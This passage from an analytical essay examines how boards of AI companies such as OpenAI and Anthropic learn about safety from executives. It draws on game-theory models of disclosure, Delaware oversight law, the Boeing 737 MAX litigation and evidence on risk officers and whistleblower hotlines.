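| GPT-4 enhancements | The board heard that a committee had approved all three | Cheap talk, until Toner asked for documents |
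| India test | The board did not hear that Microsoft had skipped a review | Withholding |
| Startup fund | The board did not hear that Altman owned it | Withholding, about the sender's interests |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Murati heard that the lawyers had waived a review | Cheap talk, until Murati asked Kwon |
| Toner's seat | Sutskever heard that McCauley wanted Toner to leave | Cheap talk, about another director |
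| Research leadership | Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, each heard that they could direct research | None of these; a management dispute |

The cheap-talk episodes differ from the release example because they involve claims that can be checked. There should be a record of whether a committee approved an enhancement, whereas nobody can look up whether a model is "safe". A claim about approval is cheap talk only as long as nobody asks for the record. OpenAI's directors could have made many of the statements they heard verifiable just by asking, and the one documented time that Toner did so, the answer changed.

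Withholding was harder to detect because, as in Dye's model, a director who did not know that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 in India had no reason to be suspicious of silence about a safety review. With a list of all current tests and deployments, including those run by partners, the directors could have asked whether each one had been reviewed.

The theory also describes the eventual outcome, in which Altman's reports could no longer change the directors' decisions, even when the reports were accurate. McCauley testified that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" in the information they received. In the simple repeated game, the board stops believing an executive as soon as it catches a lie, but OpenAI's directors took most of a year because they could not tell a lie from a mistake.

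None of these episodes clearly involves Bayesian persuasion, since the disputes were about whether reviews had happened at all. That kind of failure is cruder than persuasion and much easier for a board to catch.

### Disorder, optimism, mishandling and personal conflict

Confusion, rather than a biased sender, could also explain these reports. OpenAI was growing fast, and its managers were often unsure who had decided what. In September 2022, two months before the ChatGPT launch, Murati wrote a list of complaints that apparently went directly to Altman. Field reports that Murati described "constant panic around our projects" and wrote that Altman would call an area a failure while admitting he didn't know what was going on there. Murati proposed that Altman "get informed". A chief executive in that position could easily have believed that a committee had approved three enhancements when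 it had approved one.

Disorder alone would probably produce errors in both directions, so the board would sometimes hear that an approved feature was still awaiting review. The known errors all made it look as if less stood in the way of a release than really did. This is weak evidence, however, because people documenting Altman's dishonesty had no reason to collect errors that made a release look further off.

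Murati also described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Murati thought Altman told people what they wanted to hear. If so, the bias may have been toward avoiding conflict rather than toward releasing models. Someone with that bias would reassure a worried director and an impatient engineer by telling them incompatible things. The remedy would be the same, since comparing what two people have heard exposes the contradiction.

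Altman may also have been sincerely optimistic. Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. With evidence that poor, an executive can honestly think a launch is harmless and a review is a formality. Optimism would help explain why Altman might not mention ChatGPT or the India test, which even Campbell considered low-risk, but it does not explain a wrong statement about whether a committee had already given its approval.

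Some of the blame belongs to the directors. Sutskever called the dismissal process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. The directors also seem to have been slow to act on what they learned earlier. After Toner found two missing approvals, they could have required management to provide a written record of every approval it claimed, which would have taken almost no effort. The directors' mistakes explain a good deal about why the dismissal failed, but they don't explain why the reports had been wrong.

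Personal conflict also influenced events. Toner and Altman had frequently clashed since 2021, according to the *Journal*'s anonymous sources. Sutskever was unhappy about the promises to Pachocki, and Murati felt that Altman had undermined her already difficult job. People with such grievances are more likely to read an error as a lie, which is a good reason to discount the memo's general accusations. But the grievances do not change what the committee had approved.

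The evidence that Altman's reports to the board were unreliable is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation. The explanation makes little difference to a director deciding how far to trust the next report. If the board would have heard "approved" whether or not the committee had approved, the word carried no information. The explanation does matter in deciding what to do about the problem, because better records might be enough to fix disorder, while an executive who misleads deliberately will try to get around them. It also matters a great deal for judging Altman fairly, and no court has made a finding on it.

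### Why the informed board could not make its decision stick

By November 2023, the directors had reached a conclusion and had the legal power to act on it. In the models, the game ends when the receiver decides. At OpenAI, the outcome also depended on employees and Microsoft, who had not seen the evidence, so the board became a sender making a claim they could not check.

The board was a poor sender of information to employees. Its announcement that Altman had not been candid was cheap talk in the game-theory sense, since it came without evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the directors said little because they did not want to reveal that much of their information came from Murati. Employees who did not know this could reasonably conclude that the board had no good evidence.

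Suppose employees initially put the chance that the board had strong evidence at 50%, and expected a board with such evidence to publish it 90% of the time. When the board published nothing, they should have lowered their estimate to 9%. If they had known that the board was protecting a source, they might have expected it to publish strong evidence only 20% of the time, and they should then have lowered their estimate only to 44%.

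Murati could have changed this by speaking up. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling colleagues that she had influenced the decision. By Toner's account, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could legitimize the dismissal, and she didn't realize that this depended largely on her. Murati said that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not justified its decision. The concerns she had raised were about management, and she could have wanted Altman both to manage better and to stay.

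Many employees also had money at stake. The dismissal coincided with a tender offer that would let staff sell some of their shares, and a collapse of the company would have put that sale at risk. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft was offering jobs to everyone. Sutskever had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way", so the directors seem to have been badly informed about their own employees too.

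Even a fairly small chance of a mass departure could be enough to reverse the board's decision. Suppose, using the payoffs from the release example, that removing Altman was worth 1 to the board if the staff stayed and −4 if they left, while reinstating him was worth 0. The board should then stand by its decision only if it thinks the chance of a mass departure is below 20%. After 750 employees had signed the letter, no director could have thought the chance was that low.

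A board more willing to let the company collapse could have held out longer. Sutskever recalled the executives arguing that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever's own view at the time was that it "definitely" would not be. A threat to cause a collapse becomes much more effective once the people making it know that some directors will not accept one.

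The board could have prepared better by asking Kwon and the other people in the memo for their own accounts, hiring outside lawyers before the vote rather than after it, and finding out whether Murati would support the decision publicly. Each of these steps would have made Altman more likely to hear about the discussions. Sutskever feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear, which suggests why the directors worked in secret. Secrecy left them with evidence they had not verified and could not easily show to anyone.

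The failed dismissal also weakened the board's main penalty for false reports. If a false report has a one-in-two chance of coming to light, and the resulting dismissal has a one-in-five chance of lasting, an executive who misreports has a one-in-ten chance of losing the job for good. The threat of dismissal would then deter a false report only if losing the job were at least ten times as bad for the executive as the report was useful.

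## Whether boards want to know: friendly boards, tough boards and the duty to ask

Directors may not want to hear bad news, because acting on it can lose them their seats. Two of the OpenAI directors who acted on what they had learned about Altman were off the board within days. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a model in which a director who reveals a poor opinion of the chief executive risks losing their seat if the other directors don't share it. Many directors also don't see checking executives as their main job. The paper cites a survey by Demb and Neubauer, with few American respondents, in which 75% of directors said they set strategy but only 45% said they oversaw top management.

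### Why a tough board may hear less

Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and they need the same information for each. An executive who explains a plan in detail gets better advice, but also gives the directors the information they need to overrule the plan. Adams and Ferreira modeled this trade-off in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005; journal version 2007).

In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The executive then learns something about the company's options that the directors may not know, and decides whether to tell them. The directors then do their own research and choose how closely to monitor. If their monitoring succeeds, they impose the project they prefer. If it fails, the executive chooses the project after hearing their advice. Independent directors monitor more because their careers don't depend on the executive. The executive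 dislikes being overruled because the directors prefer different projects and because the executive values control.

An invented example shows how this can favor a friendlier board. Suppose the executive loses 1 when overruled and gains 0.3 from an informed board's advice when not overruled. An uninformed board gives useless advice and overrules the executive 10% of the time. An informed board overrules the executive 50% of the time if tough and 25% if friendly.

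| | Executive's payoff from sharing | Executive's payoff from withholding | How often the board overrules the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough board | −0.35 | −0.10 | 10%, because the executive withholds |
| Friendly board | −0.025 | −0.10 | 25%, because the executive shares |

The friendly board overrules the executive more often because it knows enough to do so.

Adams and Ferreira argue that part-time directors often don't know what information they are missing, so the directors in this model can't simply punish an executive who keeps quiet. They also consider separating the jobs of advising and monitoring, as in European countries where one board manages and another supervises. An executive can then consult the advisers without giving the monitors information to use against the executive. They conclude that rules requiring more independence can hurt shareholders when a company has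 a single board, but not when it has two. They suggest that committees of a single board can achieve some of the same separation.

### When the board can bind itself

A friendly board is less useful if directors can commit in advance to how they will use a report. In the model in *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016), shareholders pick directors who lean toward or against the chief executive's wish for larger projects. To apply the model to a release, suppose the right release level is either 0 or 1, each equally likely, and the executive has evidence that is right 90% of the time. The executive wants a release 0.5 wider than the evidence supports.

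If an unbiased board believed the executive, it would choose a release level of 0.1 after bad news and 0.9 after good news. An executive with bad news would prefer 0.6, which is closer to 0.9, and so would report good news. The directors know this, so they learn nothing from the report. If the directors themselves wanted a release wider by 0.1, they would choose 0.2 after bad news and 1.0 after good news. Both are equally far from 0.6, so an executive with bad news would no longer gain by lying.

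An unbiased board could get the same honest report by promising in advance to choose 0.2 or 1.0. Once it heard the report, it would prefer 0.1 or 0.9, so the promise works only if it is binding. In that case, shareholders gain nothing from appointing friendly directors.

Which directors are best for shareholders also depends on whether directors can investigate for themselves. Directors who disagree strongly with the executive investigate harder because they have more to lose from ignorance. Baldenius and colleagues find that friendly directors can be best for shareholders when the board can't commit and the executive is well informed. When the executive is poorly informed, or the board can commit, directors who lean against the executive can be better. These results apply to moderate disagreements. When the executive's bias is very small or very large, shareholders do best with neutral directors.

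A friendlier board would have learned little from OpenAI's managers in the week before the managers recognized that the company's models had played a part in the Hugging Face attack. This suggests boards most need to investigate when a company understands its models poorly.

### Who actually decides

A board can have the final say on paper and still have little influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In their model, a superior who has studied the options picks the best one, while one who hasn't approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. If directors know enough in 10% of cases and executives in 80%, the executives get their own proposal approved in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases.

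Executives gain more real authority when directors are overloaded or decisions are urgent. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the finished annual report to get involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee runs a similar risk because it sees a release decision after management has assembled the case.

The model also shows when an executive will help directors investigate. Suppose the directors' favorite option is worth half as much to the executive as the executive's own favorite. If the directors become informed, the executive gets that half. If they stay uninformed, an executive who has an 80% chance of being informed gets 80% of the full value on average, and so will keep quiet. An executive who knew less, or agreed with the board more, would share information.

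### Whether the argument holds for safety

The case for a friendly board depends on the executive wanting its advice. In the numerical example, the advice was worth 0.3. If it were worth only 0.05, the executive would share information only with a board that would then overrule them less than about 14% of the time, barely above the 10% rate of an uninformed board. If the advice were worth nothing, the executive would share only with a board that wouldn't use the information to overrule them more often.

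An executive who is puzzled by a safety test result might well want to discuss it with an alignment researcher such as Christiano. But one who has promised a launch date and needs only the board's approval has little to gain from a discussion.

Friendliness doesn't help at all in the original release example, where the executive gains from every release. Directors who came to share the executive's preference for release would approve even an unsafe model, so the truth wouldn't change their decision. The executive would still tell any other directors that every model is safe.

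The models of friendly boards are about what is best for shareholders, but an unsafe release can also hurt outsiders. Suppose an unsafe release still costs 4 in total, but shareholders bear only 1 and outsiders bear 3. Shareholders would then approve any AI model with less than a 50% chance of being unsafe. Releasing the high-risk model, which has a 40% chance of being unsafe, would on average gain them 0.2 and cost outsiders 1.2. These shareholders would choose directors who were too friendly from everyone else's point of view, even if the friendliness brought the board no information. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions and Anthropic's Trust are both attempts to prevent this.

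Aghion and Tirole's argument applies only to decisions where nobody knows in advance which option is best. They note that closer monitoring improves behavior when both sides know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Whether a company ran a test required by its safety framework is usually this second kind of question, so directors have little to gain from being gentle about it.

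They also point out that when one option is harmful and the subordinate can produce hard evidence, an uninformed superior can refuse every proposal until the subordinate shows evidence that rules out the harmful option. A board does this when it insists on a test log for the high-risk model. So the argument for a friendly board seems strongest for early, open-ended discussions of ambiguous findings, and weakest for the decision to release.

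### How executives influence who sits on the board

Chief executives can also make a board friendlier by influencing who joins it. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models this as a bargain between the chief executive and the existing directors. As Adams and colleagues explain, the directors watch how the company performs and revise their opinion of the chief executive. They then either replace the chief executive or negotiate with them over pay and new board members. Later, the board decides whether to make the effort to learn more about the chief executive's ability, and a less independent board is less likely to do so.

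A successful chief executive is hard to replace and so can ask for more pay, a friendlier board or both. Directors concede more easily on the board. They think its current level of independence is about right, so they lose very little from a small reduction, whereas they lose a full dollar for every extra dollar of pay. If the loss from reduced independence is the square of the reduction, for instance, a reduction of 0.1 means a loss of only 0.01, while a raise of 0.1 means a loss of 0.1. After several rounds of success, such concessions can leave a company with a board that rarely investigates.

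The evidence mostly fits. According to Adams and colleagues, research by Boone and others found that boards were less independent where chief executives had served longer and owned more shares. Baker and Gompers also found less independent boards where chief executives had more bargaining power, but no significant link with length of service. Success can produce a friendly board, so finding one at a successful company doesn't show that friendliness caused the success.

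The staff's threat to leave OpenAI in November 2023 showed how hard Altman was to replace, and the departure of two critics from the board fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model. But much of the pressure came from employees and business partners, whom the model leaves out. At Anthropic, trustees rather than sitting directors choose four of the seven directors, which should make it harder for executives to bargain over those seats.

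### When executives can ask an AI instead

Executives might confide in a friendly board because they need advice, but that need may be shrinking. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a working paper revised in August 2026, study a chief executive who looks for deals and can't always assess them alone. Asking the directors for help makes the chief executive look less able and raises the risk of dismissal. The board will therefore hear about such problems only if it is friendly enough to keep a chief executive even when a better one is available.

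An AI system gives the chief executive another source of advice, one that is private and costs almost nothing. The more problems it can solve that the chief executive can't, the less reason the chief executive has to go to the board. In the model, shareholders respond by making the board friendlier still and cutting the chief executive's pay. The company loses value, and the chief executive gains nothing because the lower pay exactly cancels the benefit of a more secure job.

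If the AI instead improves the chief executive's own skills, the company gains value, but the board still becomes friendlier. A more productive chief executive needs less pay to stay motivated, and lower pay gives the chief executive less reason to be open with the board. Giving directors AI tools reduces these effects, but reverses them only if AI improves the directors' abilities much more than the chief executive's.

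This is a model of business deals, and nobody has yet tested it on boards. But an executive at an AI company could easily ask an AI whether a worrying result matters, accept a reassuring answer and never mention the result to a director. The answer might also make the executive too confident. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people who could see an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know" and were more confident, but were right less often.

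A friendlier board, the remedy in the model, is a poor fit for safety because it also monitors less. A duty to report at fixed times would work better because it applies whether or not the executive wants the board's help.

### What Delaware law expects directors to ask

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives directors some reasons to ask questions and some reasons not to. Section 141(e) of the corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. It doesn't mention officers' incentives to make their reports look good. Directors who accept a reassuring report from management are therefore usually protected, unless they have reason to doubt it.

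The main duty to ask comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Directors are very hard to hold liable under this standard. As the law firm Goodwin (2019) explains, shareholders can't win just by showing that the reporting system failed or was ineffective. They have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, for example because they knew they weren't doing their jobs.

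The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about Blue Bell Creameries, a privately held ice cream maker. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, a listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder sued the directors, and the court allowed the case to proceed.

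Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that its managers had regularly reported to the board on operations. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court replied that nominal compliance did not mean the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. The board had no food safety committee, and managers decided whether their reports mentioned the subject. JD Supra quotes the court as saying that *Caremark* "would be a chimera" if such a discretionary system were enough for something so central to the business. The directors had allegedly received some favorable information about food safety but not the reports that gave a much worse picture.

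This is the withholding problem in Dye's model. A duty to report every quarter would ease it, because a missing report would then be suspicious.

According to the law firm Willkie (2019), the court also held that judges must take friendships seriously when they decide whether a director can be impartial. A friendly board might hear more from managers, but a court may be less willing to trust its decisions about whether to sue them.

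Executives have had a similar duty since January 2023, when the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, ruled in a suit accusing McDonald's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, which includes reporting serious warnings to their superiors or the board. A head of safety at an AI company would presumably have this duty too. Liability again requires bad faith, so an officer who was merely optimistic is unlikely to be liable.

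### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

The best-known test of these duties is a lawsuit that shareholders brought on Boeing's behalf against its directors after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An automated system that pilots knew little about had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* puts the crashes' cost to Boeing at about $22.5 billion as of 2020.

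In September 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the shareholders' case against Boeing's directors go forward (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). According to The D&O Diary (2021), the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the first crash and the second. At this stage, a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the court did not decide whether the directors had broken the law.

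On those facts, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the board didn't regularly discuss it. Employees had no channel for taking safety concerns to the directors. Managers sometimes mentioned safety when reporting on production or the approval of a new plane, but they chose when to do so and what to include. The judge, Morgan Zurn, described these reports as one-sided at best. A director could have attended these meetings for years without hearing about a complaint that had reached management.

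After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the plane was safe. According to the court, the board first held a call about the crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The directors treated the crash largely as a publicity problem and a legal risk, and delayed their own investigation. The board could have set up a safety committee at any time, but did so only after the second plane crashed, less than five months after the first.

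The court ruled against the directors partly because emails and press interviews suggested that some of them knew the board's oversight had been thin while claiming in public that it had been active. In *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors replied that the court had seen only a partial record. They said they were confident about what the full record would show, including complete transcripts from David Calhoun, a director who had since become chief executive.

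No court tested that reply, because the parties settled for $237.5 million, about 1% of what the crashes had cost Boeing by 2020. Insurers paid, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that the court had dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The dismissal came more than a year before the McDonald's decision, so a similar suit today could put more pressure on the executives who wrote the reports.

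In a later Boeing case, however, Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed oversight claims against current and former directors and employees. The August 2026 ruling came in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), whose plaintiffs included Ohio public pension funds. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), partners at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, write that the court emphasized the deference it owes to directors. By this time, Boeing's board had had a safety committee for years. The two rulings fit the general pattern of *Caremark* cases, in which directors face some legal risk if they never tried to inform themselves but very little if they tried and failed.

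### How far these duties reach AI companies

Directors of a public benefit corporation owe the same duty of oversight as other directors. AI models are nearly the whole business at OpenAI and Anthropic, much as ice cream was at Blue Bell, so a court would probably regard the models' safety as central to the company. That is less certain at Alphabet or Meta, where AI is one business among several.

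A harder question is whether *Caremark* covers AI safety risks. *Caremark* claims usually involve a company breaking the law, and in a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery was reluctant to extend them to ordinary business risk. Federal agencies regulate food and aircraft in detail, but few laws have set safety standards for AI models. California's SB 53 helps to fill this gap, because a large developer that breaches its own safety framework may now be breaking the law. Its directors therefore need some way to learn of breaches.

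The people a model might harm can't enforce the board's duty of oversight. An oversight suit belongs to the company, so normally only a shareholder can bring it, and any damages go to the company. Boeing lost money over the crashes because customers, regulators and bereaved families could all make it pay. The threat of a shareholder suit would be a weak deterrent if an AI company caused harm that nobody could trace to it, or a disaster larger than it could pay for.

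Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue over how directors balance profit against the public interest. They normally need 2% of the shares, but at a listed company $2 million worth is enough, so Anthropic's listing made such suits much easier to bring. But under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, so oversight of it depends mainly on state attorneys general.

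### Whether liability makes directors avoid warnings

Directors can be liable for ignoring a warning but usually have a good defense if they never received one, which could give them a reason to prefer not to hear. Suppose one model in ten has a serious problem that a reporting system would reveal. Suppose also that acting on the warning would put a burden of 2 units on a director, in conflict with management and lost time, while ignoring it would bring 5 units of expected liability. The director would act, so the reporting system would add an average burden of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units per model. If only ignored warnings led to liability, a director could avoid this burden by having no system.

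The duty to set up a system is meant to remove that option. Suppose that half of the undetected problems lead to harm, and that courts penalize one in five boards that had no system when harm occurred. A director without a system then faces a penalty for 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1% of models. A self-interested director prefers to be warned only if the penalty exceeds 20, which is ten times the cost of acting on a warning.

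Directors seldom face personal losses on that scale. Enron's directors paid investors $168 million after its collapse, according to Adams and colleagues, but only $13 million of this was their own money. Insurance covers most of the rest in such cases, as it did at Boeing. Fear of lawsuits is therefore probably too weak to make many directors seek out warnings or avoid them. Directors may care more about their reputations, and a disaster the board never asked about can damage theirs badly.

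Written records also make it riskier for directors to remain ignorant about safety. Stockholders can inspect certain company records before they sue, and at both Blue Bell and Boeing the lack of safety discussions in the board's minutes counted against the directors. The law firm Weil (2021) therefore advised boards to document their oversight of safety as well as carry it out. Since 2025, however, Delaware has limited these inspections mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Emails like those that embarrassed Boeing's directors would now be harder to obtain, which gives boards a reason to keep difficult discussions out of the formal record and have them elsewhere.

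A board can meet its legal duty without learning much. A quarterly safety report would probably satisfy a court even if managers wrote all of it and the directors had no way to check it. *Caremark* requires a good-faith attempt at a reporting system, but it doesn't require that any of the information come from someone independent of management.

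## Independent reporting lines: giving the board a second source

Directors who want safety information that management has not selected need another source, such as the engineer who ran a test, a risk officer or an internal auditor. In a sender-receiver game, this person is a second sender. How much they help depends largely on what they want and on what happens to people who speak up.

### What a second source is worth

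In the earlier example of the routine model, suppose a conclusive test result exists half the time. Of every 100 such models, ten are unsafe, and management has a bad result for five of those ten and hides it. The board approves every model that arrives without results, so its average gain is 0.5. If staff get a hidden bad result to the board 60% of the time, the board stops three of the five releases. Each would have meant a loss of 4, so the average gain rises by 0.12 to 0.62. If fear of retaliation cuts the 60% to 10%, the average gain is only 0.52.

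| Hidden bad results that reach the board | Chance that a model is unsafe, after silence | Board's average gain | Executive's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.52 | 0.995 |
| 60% | 13% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Even if the board received every hidden result, it would gain 0.70 rather than the 0.90 it would gain from knowing the truth. The other five unsafe models have no result to pass on. Staff who pass on results may make this problem worse, because an executive who expects a bad result to reach the board has more reason not to run the test.

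A second source can benefit executives as well as the board. If results exist 60% of the time, a model has a 22% chance of being dangerous when the executive reports nothing. The board therefore refuses every model presented without results, and the board and the executive each gain 0.54 on average. If staff then pass on 60% of the results the executive hides, the chance of danger when the board hears nothing falls to 15%, and the board can approve the model. The board's average gain rises to 0.64 and the executive's to 0.96. An executive who complains that the board is holding up safe models might therefore benefit from protecting staff who could report safety problems.

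### Which second senders add information

A second source with a test log is useful whatever they want, but one who can offer only an opinion is harder to use. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) extended Crawford and Sobel's game to two experts who both know the state and speak in turn in front of the decision-maker. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker does no better by hearing both than by hearing only the less biased one. For example, a second manager who also wants a wider release has no reason to correct the first one's exaggeration. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, because the second gains by exposing the first. One round does not reveal everything, but Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate with rebuttals sometimes can.

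A board can still learn from two managers who both favor release if the directors question them separately. Suppose both managers know the right release level, and the board adopts the lower of their two answers. A manager who expects the other to tell the truth gains nothing by exaggerating, because the other's answer still sets the release level. This method fails if the two agree on a story beforehand, and it makes the board too cautious if one of them mistakenly answers too low.

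Without evidence, someone who would object to every release tells the board as little as an executive who would approve every one. But the board does not need warnings to be very reliable. If it approves a model only when the chance that the model is unsafe is 20% or less, a warning justifies holding a model back when more than one in five such warnings is right.

The second sender's interests also affect how hard they look for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares one investigator who searches for arguments on both sides with two who search for one side each, when the organization can reward people only according to what it decides. Suppose each search costs its investigator 1 and finds something 40% of the time, and that evidence on both sides leaves the decision where it started. A single investigator who has searched one side has little reason to search the other,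 because doing so raises the chance of changing the decision only from 40% to 48%. The reward would have to be 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile, and the organization would pay 6 on average. If it instead rewards each of two advocates when their own side wins, it can get both to search by paying an average total of 2.

By this reasoning, an AI company should not make the same person responsible for launching on time and for finding reasons not to launch. Advocates also hide information that hurts their case, so the board has to hear from both sides.

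### How executives can silence a second source

Management can win over the board's second source or frighten them. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) examines the first case. A supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about a subordinate, who can offer something in return for hiding it. The offer need not be money, since people who work together can trade favors for years. To keep the supervisor honest, the organization has to make reporting worth at least as much to them as the best offer for silence.

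In the release example, burying a failed test is worth 1 to the executive, so the executive might offer a risk officer up to 1. The board loses 4 from an unsafe release, so it could outbid that offer. In most companies, though, the chief executive also decides the risk officer's pay, promotion and dismissal. A board would probably find it easier to take those powers away than to try to outbid a chief executive who has them.

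*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models threats against informants. In the model, someone who can punish an informant learns about a complaint only from how the authority reacts to it. If a board investigates only after a complaint, every investigation reveals that somebody complained, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who. To weaken this link, the paper proposes that the authority sometimes investigate without a complaint and not always react visibly to one.

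Suppose staff complain about 5% of releases. If the board reviews only those releases, every review reveals that someone complained. If it also reviews a random 20% of the rest, only 21% of reviews follow a complaint, but the board has to do 19 extra reviews for every 100 releases. In the model, effective threats and good conduct both produce few complaints, so the board also has reason to be cautious about a quiet hotline.

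Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, using phone surveys of workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer. The survey system recorded some answers as complaints at random, so a worker could always deny having made one. After the researchers corrected for the random entries, the share of workers reporting physical harassment rose from 1.5% to almost 6%, and the share reporting sexual harassment rose from 1.8% to almost 7%. Attempts to build rapport with the workers made no significant difference. Random entries would protect an engineer at an AI company less well, because safety concerns are much more specific than yes-or-no answers, and the details of a test can identify the person who ran it.

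### Risk officers, internal auditors, private sessions and hotlines

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies adopt a structure common in banking. The first line is the researchers and product teams who create risks and manage them day to day. The second is a risk function, often under a chief risk officer, that advises and challenges them. The third is internal audit, whose employees check whether the first two lines are working and report to the board.

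Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that an internal audit team could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Professional standards for internal auditors already give the board a say in hiring and dismissing the head of audit, which limits what a chief executive can threaten or offer that person. Schuett also notes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only as well as its staff can recognize bad practices. This last drawback is serious in AI safety, where experts disagree about which tests are meaningful.

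A risk officer and an internal auditor would give the board different information. The risk officer takes part in release decisions and can object before they are final, but may become attached to a plan after helping to shape it. The auditor is less involved in those decisions and often reviews them later. An auditor who found in September that monitors had been off during a test in May would help the board decide how much to trust the next report, but would be too late to help it decide whether to stop the test.

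| Design | What the board could learn | How executives could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer whom only the board can dismiss | A second opinion on a release before the decision | Leave the officer out of early discussions; keep control of the officer's staff and budget |
| Head of internal audit who reports to the board | Whether tests and safeguards match management's account of them | Delay access; hold out the prospect of a better job in management |
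| Private sessions without the chief executive | Whether separate accounts agree | Choose who attends; settle on one account beforehand |
| Anonymous channel | Problems the directors did not know to ask about | Work out who complained; have company lawyers filter the complaints |

Private sessions are the least expensive way to give the board a second source. The New York Stock Exchange requires the outside directors of its listed companies to meet regularly without management, and their audit committees to meet separately with the internal auditors. An employee who attends a private session still works for the chief executive, so the directors will hear more if the meetings are routine. If they summon an engineer only when something has gone wrong, everyone will know why.

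Anonymous channels protect the sender better, but directors cannot easily question someone they cannot identify, and a complaint without a document is weak evidence because a false one is just as easy to send. The channel therefore works best alongside an auditor who can follow up. An employee only has to say which test to look at, and the auditor can obtain the log under a general right of access without revealing why.

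The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron's collapse, requires the audit committees of listed US companies to set up confidential, anonymous channels for complaints about accounting and auditing. Anthropic has had to meet this rule since its listing. The rule would not cover a warning about a dangerous model unless the company had also misled investors.

### What happened at banks and on company hotlines

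Banks provide some of the best evidence on risk officers. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored about 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depended partly on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was among the five best-paid executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

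That score mostly measures the risk officer's status. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied the reporting line itself in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had higher stock returns and returns on equity during the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

Neither study could assign risk officers at random, and cautious banks may both empower their risk officers and take fewer risks. A bank's risk officer can also draw on decades of data about failed loans, an advantage that AI companies lack. The results make it plausible that a reporting line to the board helps, but they provide little evidence of how much it would help at OpenAI or Anthropic.

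*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) provides the main evidence on hotlines. It uses records of more than a million reports that employees of US public companies made through NAVEX Global, a company that runs such systems. Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines afterwards. Stubben and Welch wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that a typical (one standard deviation) difference in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. A high number of reports therefore seems to be a sign that staff trust the channel. Here too, though, well-run companies may simply have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Many of the reports were also about ordinary workplace problems, which are easier to recognize than a flaw in a safety test.

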